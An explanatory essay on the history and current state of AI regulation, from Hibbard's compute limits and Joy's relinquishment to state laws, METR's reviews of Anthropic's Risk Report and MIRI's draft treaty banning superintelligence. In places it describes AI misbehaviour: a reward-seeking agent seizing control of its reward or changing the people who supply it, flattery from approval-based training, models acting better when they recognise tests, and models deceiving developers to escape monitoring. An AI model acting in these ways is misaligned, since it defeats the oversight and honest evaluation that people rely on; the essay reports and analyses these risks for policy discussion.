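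*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a more general form of the problem, a thought experiment by Ring and Orseau in which an agent can use a "delusion box" to control what it observes, including its own reward. An agent that seeks only reward will choose the box, because it gives the maximum reward of 1 at every step and the average without it is lower. The agent could also get the maximum reward by changing the people who supply the reward.

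A law containing Hibbard's rule would have required a goal that Hibbard renounced nine years later, which is what Yudkowsky had feared from official theories. Developers now use a milder, related method in which they train one model to predict which answers people will approve of, and reward another for producing such answers. A familiar side effect is flattery, which is a much smaller problem than the one in the thought experiments but also comes from rewarding signs of approval.

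However, one remark in Yudkowsky's reply lends some support to regulation. He said that if he were inclined to pass regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's architecture as "invariably fatal". If he was right about the design, banning it would improve the odds of a Friendly AI, though it would not guarantee one. Hibbard replied that such a ban would ensure safety only "by eliminating intelligence".

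### How the computing threshold has aged

Hibbard set the threshold at 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second to exclude intelligence much greater than a human's. In 2003, the kind of facility where he expected the first AI to appear ran at 4 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 4% of that threshold.

A single Nvidia B200, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 2.25 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, which is more than twice the threshold. On the 64-bit numbers that scientists use for precise simulations, it performs only about 4 × 10<sup>13</sup>, well below the threshold. Hibbard's draft doesn't specify the type of number, so a court could not tell whether the rule covered the chip.

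His limits for individual chips were 1,000 to 10,000 times lower, at 10<sup>12</sup> or 10<sup>11</sup> operations per second. He thought 10<sup>12</sup> would be plenty for ordinary users. By 2023 Apple was selling phones in which the AI component alone performed almost 35 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second. Unless officials had raised the limits repeatedly, the restrictions on open sales would have covered these phones.

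The general approach of regulating by computing power has held up better than the specific numbers. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, and the largest AI projects are hard to hide because they need enormous buildings and a great deal of electricity. Recent laws also use computing power to decide whom they cover, but their thresholds are based on the total operations used to train a model rather than a machine's speed. California's threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which a machine running at Hibbard's limit would take about 3,200 years to reach.

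### What legislatures have required

Yudkowsky predicted that the only enforceable regulations would be adversarial requirements such as "nonoverridable Asimov Laws". Four laws, three of them American, now provide a test of this prediction. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describe the main duties under the American laws.

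| Law | Main duties for the largest developers | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |
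| EU AI Act | Test the most powerful general-purpose models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents | August 2025 |

These laws place duties on companies, and none of them prescribes an AI's goals. The American ones let each company write its own safety framework, so they don't commit anyone to a single theory of Friendliness. Yudkowsky's forecast of what lawmakers would demand has been wrong so far, though his forecast was about Congress, and three of these laws come from states and one from Europe.

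A few provisions do treat AI as something to restrain. The EU requires that people overseeing "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. An amendment has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). California requires companies to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring. This duty doesn't depend on anyone building an unbreakable command into the model.

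These laws mostly avoid Yudkowsky's verification objection rather than answer it. A court can check whether a company published a framework, followed it and reported an incident on time, but it can't infer from this that the company's AI is safe. The laws satisfy his first condition by giving up the second. They may still reduce risk, because critics can hold a company to the plans it has to publish, which is the kind of informed pressure he wanted. Illinois goes further by requiring audits, but an auditor still needs a reliable way to judge what a model might do.

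### How much outsiders can verify

The experience of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, shows how difficult that is. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers did not intend. It considers severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment "very unlikely", but lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

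Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this case for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable. They also found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is close to Yudkowsky's point that outsiders can inspect a project's procedures but can't establish its AI's goals.

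The reviewers had only Anthropic's internal report, so some of their uncertainty may come from limited access. Even so, examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on extensive private data about a different danger, the use of AI to speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Better access can therefore let outsiders challenge a company on specific points, even if nobody can yet certify that a model's goals are safe.

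In September, before either review appeared, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised wider access, pledging to give embedded outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in SE Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). This resembles Hibbard's proposal for inspectors inside design teams, but his inspectors would have worked under a licensing law, with the burden of proof on the designers. SE Gyges objects that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. In October, Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review but did not use it.

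## The case against relinquishment, and Yudkowsky's later call for a ban

Most of today's AI laws let companies keep building more powerful systems as long as they publish plans and report incidents. Bill Joy wanted whole lines of research to stop. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that stopping them was impossible and that even trying would do harm, but he now campaigns for a worldwide ban.

### Joy's proposal

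Joy was most worried about self-replication. A bomb explodes only once, he wrote, but one robot or engineered organism can become many. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time. With the new technologies, knowledge alone might be enough, so a small group or a single person could cause mass destruction. He considered defensive shields but concluded that they would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they guarded against. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic course, which meant restricting the development of the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

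Joy's precedent was biological weapons. The United States unconditionally gave up developing them because they took enormous effort to create but others could then easily copy them. Governments wrote this renunciation into the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, and Joy hoped they could build on it until giving up dangerous technologies became a habit.

Joy wanted compliance verified in much the same way as for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale", covering computer networks as well as physical sites, with new protections for companies' trade secrets. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code of conduct resembling the Hippocratic oath and report violations even if they suffered for it. Joy expected strong resistance to the loss of privacy. He also saw that verification is hardest when forbidden work looks like legitimate work, as it often would with technologies with so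 many commercial uses.

The precedent is weaker than Joy made it seem. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years after signing it. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted this in 1992, but Joy's article doesn't mention it. Joy's account of the danger also makes his remedy harder to carry out, because if knowledge is all that anyone needs, inspectors have no large factory to look for.

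### Why one defector is enough

Yudkowsky distinguishes between two kinds of technology. Cloning and genetically modified food affect society only if many people use them, so a backlash that keeps them rare has largely succeeded. AI and nanotechnology are "catalytic", meaning they change everything once any one party develops them, so a ban has to prevent anyone, anywhere, from ever doing so.

Yudkowsky saw no way for humanity as a whole to give up AI. Joy kept writing that "we" must give up these technologies, and Yudkowsky replied that humanity has no such unity. If "we" could decide not to develop AI, he argued, "we" could more easily end world hunger. At most, the United States and most other countries might adopt a policy against AI. Computers would keep improving, which would bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller factions, then of "a lone hacker in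 a basement". He suggested that anyone who also wanted to halt the progress of computers should first, as a test case, get the whole planet to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

A ban that failed would also change who built the first AI. Researchers who obeyed the law would stop, and the lead would pass to a rogue state or fringe group that was less likely to care about Friendliness. The remaining projects would work in secret, out of reach of academic discussion and informal pressure. For Yudkowsky, a ban on development therefore makes sense only if delaying AI by a few years is worth letting a lawbreaker build it first.

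Yudkowsky's criticism of the word "we" is a little unfair. Joy wrote "If we could agree, as a species", which doesn't claim that agreement exists. He also described the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear technology. The larger problem is that Yudkowsky doesn't answer Joy's proposals for verification. If inspectors could find a secret project early enough to stop it, one party's decision to cheat would not be enough to defeat the ban.

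The "fine-grained" renunciations that Kurzweil accepted fall between the two positions. Besides the Foresight Institute's guideline, he suggested banning any self-copying device that carried its own instructions for replication. Devices would instead have to fetch them from a secure central server, which could withhold them. He also wanted oversight by regulators and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. Such a narrow ban works only if inspectors can recognise the dangerous feature and builders can do without it. In 2001 nobody had identified such a feature for AI, but the size of a training run has since become the main candidate.

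### The rule against suppression

Yudkowsky had made much of this argument two years earlier. In September 1999 Edwin Evans suggested, on a mailing list they shared, that banning nanotechnology might postpone a disaster, since the work took so much money and organisation. Yudkowsky (1999) replied in *Principle of Nonsuppression* that Iraq might then get nanotechnology instead of the United States. He argued that a ban on AI would force its developers to work in secret, where the public could not supervise them or correct their errors. He also expected a campaign against one technology to spread to the others, and warned that anyone who pushed for a "Nanotechnology Suppression Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill".

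He was "still running the numbers" at that point, but by January 2000 he had made nonsuppression a principle. *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000), a statement of beliefs for people who wanted to create superhuman intelligence, added that supporters of rival technologies would waste their strength trying to ban each other's work. Yudkowsky also thought delay was pointless, because somebody would eventually build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and in the meantime people would die of old age.

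Yudkowsky did not object to all coercion, however. In the same document he supported stopping the spread of dangerous technologies such as nuclear weapons, and opposed only attempts to prevent their development. He had gone much further in a message of 2 September 1999, writing that if Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, succeeded, he would favour its "immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get the technology. He thought force could contain an invention once its first owner had overwhelming power, but that before then nobody was strong enough to stop everyone else. den Otter called the nonsuppression principle defeatist and pointed out that governments had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without conquering anyone.

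### Fear, public opinion and informed opponents

Yudkowsky thought relinquishment could not work, and that people kept proposing it because it satisfied two emotional urges. The first is to run from a threat, which he had already argued people do even when a "10-degree course change" would be safer. The second is to feel in control, which leads people to interfere with a dangerous process even if they make it worse. He concluded that supporters of relinquishment would not plan for failure, and would neither notice nor care if they were helping unFriendly AI to arrive first.

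Yudkowsky gives no evidence that Joy or anyone else reasoned this way, and frightened people can still be right. His prediction about planning is easier to check. Joy wrote at length about how to verify a ban but did not say what anyone should do if AI arrived despite it, so Yudkowsky had a point about Joy.

Yudkowsky also expected public hostility to do harm even without a ban. It would slow AI research but hardly affect progress in computer hardware, so more computing power would be available when someone finally built an AI. The public would tar Friendly AI "with the same brush" as the rest of the field, and an "us vs. them" attitude would make his theory harder to understand. He allowed that hostility might hold back careless projects more than careful ones.

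An opposition group could avoid most of this damage if it understood that AIs would not have human psychology and warned only of realistic dangers. Yudkowsky thought it "spectacularly unlikely" that such a group would ever exist. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories know the technology from the inside, but they are an imperfect match for the group he described because they asked for a way to control the speed of development rather than for relinquishment. His own institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is a much closer match.

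### How Yudkowsky came to support a ban

The change took more than twenty years. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) sorted strategies by how many people had to cooperate. A "local" strategy needs only one capable group, a "majoritarian" one needs most people in a larger body, such as a legislature, and a "unanimous" one fails if anyone refuses. Speeding up a good technology is local, slowing a bad one is majoritarian, and halting one completely tends to require unanimity, which he still called impossible. But he now treated slowing a technology as difficult rather than hopeless, and he suggested asking how much freedom people had to speed up or delay each one.

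In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) argued that a restrictive global agreement would be difficult to enforce because AI would bring such large benefits and competitive advantages. They also suspected that AI would require new insights into software, not just faster hardware. This weakened the 2001 argument that growing computing power would by itself make AI available to everyone.

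In March 2023, Yudkowsky argued in *Time* magazine that governments should agree to shut down the large computer clusters that train AI, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and lower that limit as algorithms improved. The article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, also called for governments to track every AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wrote, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

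Yudkowsky later became far more pessimistic. In 2001 he had hoped that whoever was bright enough to build the first AI could also make it Friendly. By 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) quotes the book's thesis that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques". The paper adds that nobody can adjust the numbers inside a trained AI to give it a chosen goal.

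By the formula for comparing a ban with going ahead, p > 1 − D/F, a ban can now be the safer choice. Suppose, for illustration, that developing superintelligence now carries a 90% risk of extinction (D) and a failed ban leaves a 95% risk (F). The ban needs a chance of success (p) above 1 − 0.90/0.95, or about 5%. With a 10% chance, the total risk under the ban is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%. The gamble in Yudkowsky's 2001 example happens to carry the same risk, but here the alternative is slightly worse, at 90%.

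People who think the danger is smaller can either favour or oppose a ban, depending on what they expect if it fails. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, but that does not settle the matter, because a failed ban may carry a larger risk. If a failed ban would also leave a 10% risk, a ban is worth trying if it has any chance of success. If secrecy and careless builders would raise the risk to 20%, the ban needs a better than even chance of succeeding.

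### What the proposed treaty would do

Scher and his co-authors belong to MIRI's technical governance team, and their draft agreement is the most detailed version of the ban. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, repeats that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI by present methods. It sets out these main limits, with chips measured against the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip:

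| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster equal to more than 16 H100 chips | Must move to a monitored facility |
| Research on much better general-purpose training methods or more efficient AI chips | Monitored or banned |

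The United States and China would lead the agreement and check each other through inspections and their own intelligence services. Existing AI models would stay in use, and the inspectors could approve specialised training for purposes such as medicine. A country could withdraw only after giving 12 months' notice, during which the others would make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

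The draft still accepts Yudkowsky's old premise that one defector is enough to defeat a ban. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would probably last a couple of years. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book, warns that the nuclear non-proliferation treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring weapons, and that even one such failure would be too many with superintelligence.

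The drafters therefore don't rely on everyone's consent. The book's version bars countries that stay out from owning the chips and factories that could lead to superintelligence. MIRI lists further measures against anyone who tries to build it, starting with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could carry out narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities. They would have to explain their reasons publicly and stop once the forbidden work ended. These measures directly address the 2001 chapter's assumption that states outside a ban would be free to carry on. They also revive the readiness to use force that Yudkowsky had shown in 1999, though governments would now use it before anyone succeeded.

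### Whether anyone could enforce it

Yudkowsky's lone hacker has not appeared. MIRI puts the price of 16 H100 chips at roughly $500,000, and each chip performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 23,000 of them running at half speed for 100 days. At MIRI's price, the chips alone would cost around $730 million. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines TSMC uses. Hibbard's 2003 plan to control chip sales looks more practical in this market, and inspectors have large facilities to look for, which Joy's account seemed to rule out.

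The United States already uses this bottleneck against China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* (November 2026) that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost access to this computing power entirely. Chip controls can therefore slow a capable developer. But Chinese companies got around earlier controls by using Nvidia chips in other countries, and slowing one rival is far easier than stopping every developer, including your own.

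Better algorithms are a harder problem. If they halved the computing power needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> within seven years. The treaty's officials could lower the limits, but they would then have to monitor ever smaller computers, so the draft restricts research as well as chips. According to the annotated version, enforcement might still become "substantially more difficult" if somebody invented a kind of AI that needed fewer specialised chips.

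Restricting research again raises Joy's problem of telling forbidden work from legitimate work. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, acknowledges that benign AI activities are hard to distinguish from dangerous ones. Two researchers discussing a better training method are also harder to find than a chip factory.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, create another gap. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, only four times the proposed limit. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of a trillion-parameter model, *The Next Web* reported. No treaty can recall the copies people already have. The draft limits further training of these models, but its own numbers make that limit hard to enforce. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that could stay outside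 monitored facilities, would need about two years at full speed to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only about ten weeks to reach the lower limit for modifying existing models.

The political obstacle is even larger. Scher and colleagues say that governments do not yet have the will to adopt such an agreement. MIRI hopes that a crisis or a surge of public support could change this quickly. It proposes that the United States and China start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate binding limits.

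### The case against a halt today

Some people who want more control over AI still oppose stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei proposed giving governments the power to block risky training. He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he rejects a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called even this plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

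The philosopher Max More objects that a halt would also lead to deaths, because advanced AI might cure ageing. Yudkowsky made the same argument in *The Singularitarian Principles*, citing 150,000 deaths a day worldwide. At that rate, about 550 million people die in a decade. Even if AI would end all these deaths immediately, a ten-year delay would save more of the people now alive than it would let die if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about seven percentage points. The case for delay would be stronger if the cure were slower or less complete, but a delay would save nobody unless it made AI safer.

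More also fears that only a global authoritarian regime could prevent AI development. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement carries some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present course carries more. They also admit that it would mean giving up useful AI abilities, ending the American lead and imposing costs on industry and financial markets. These drawbacks explain why many people would reject a ban if the risk were low. A reader commenting on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* in 2023 thought most people would find Yudkowsky's proposals "deranged" if the risk was about 1% but would embrace them at 50% or more.

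Other readers objected most to the airstrikes. One commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was alarmed that a prominent figure wanted governments to commit in advance to attacking other countries, including nuclear powers. The comparison of risks should include the danger of such a war. In the example with a 90% risk from going ahead and a 10% chance of a successful ban, the ban lowers the total risk by only 4.5 percentage points. If enforcing it raised the risk of extinction by more than that, through nuclear war or otherwise, going ahead would be safer.
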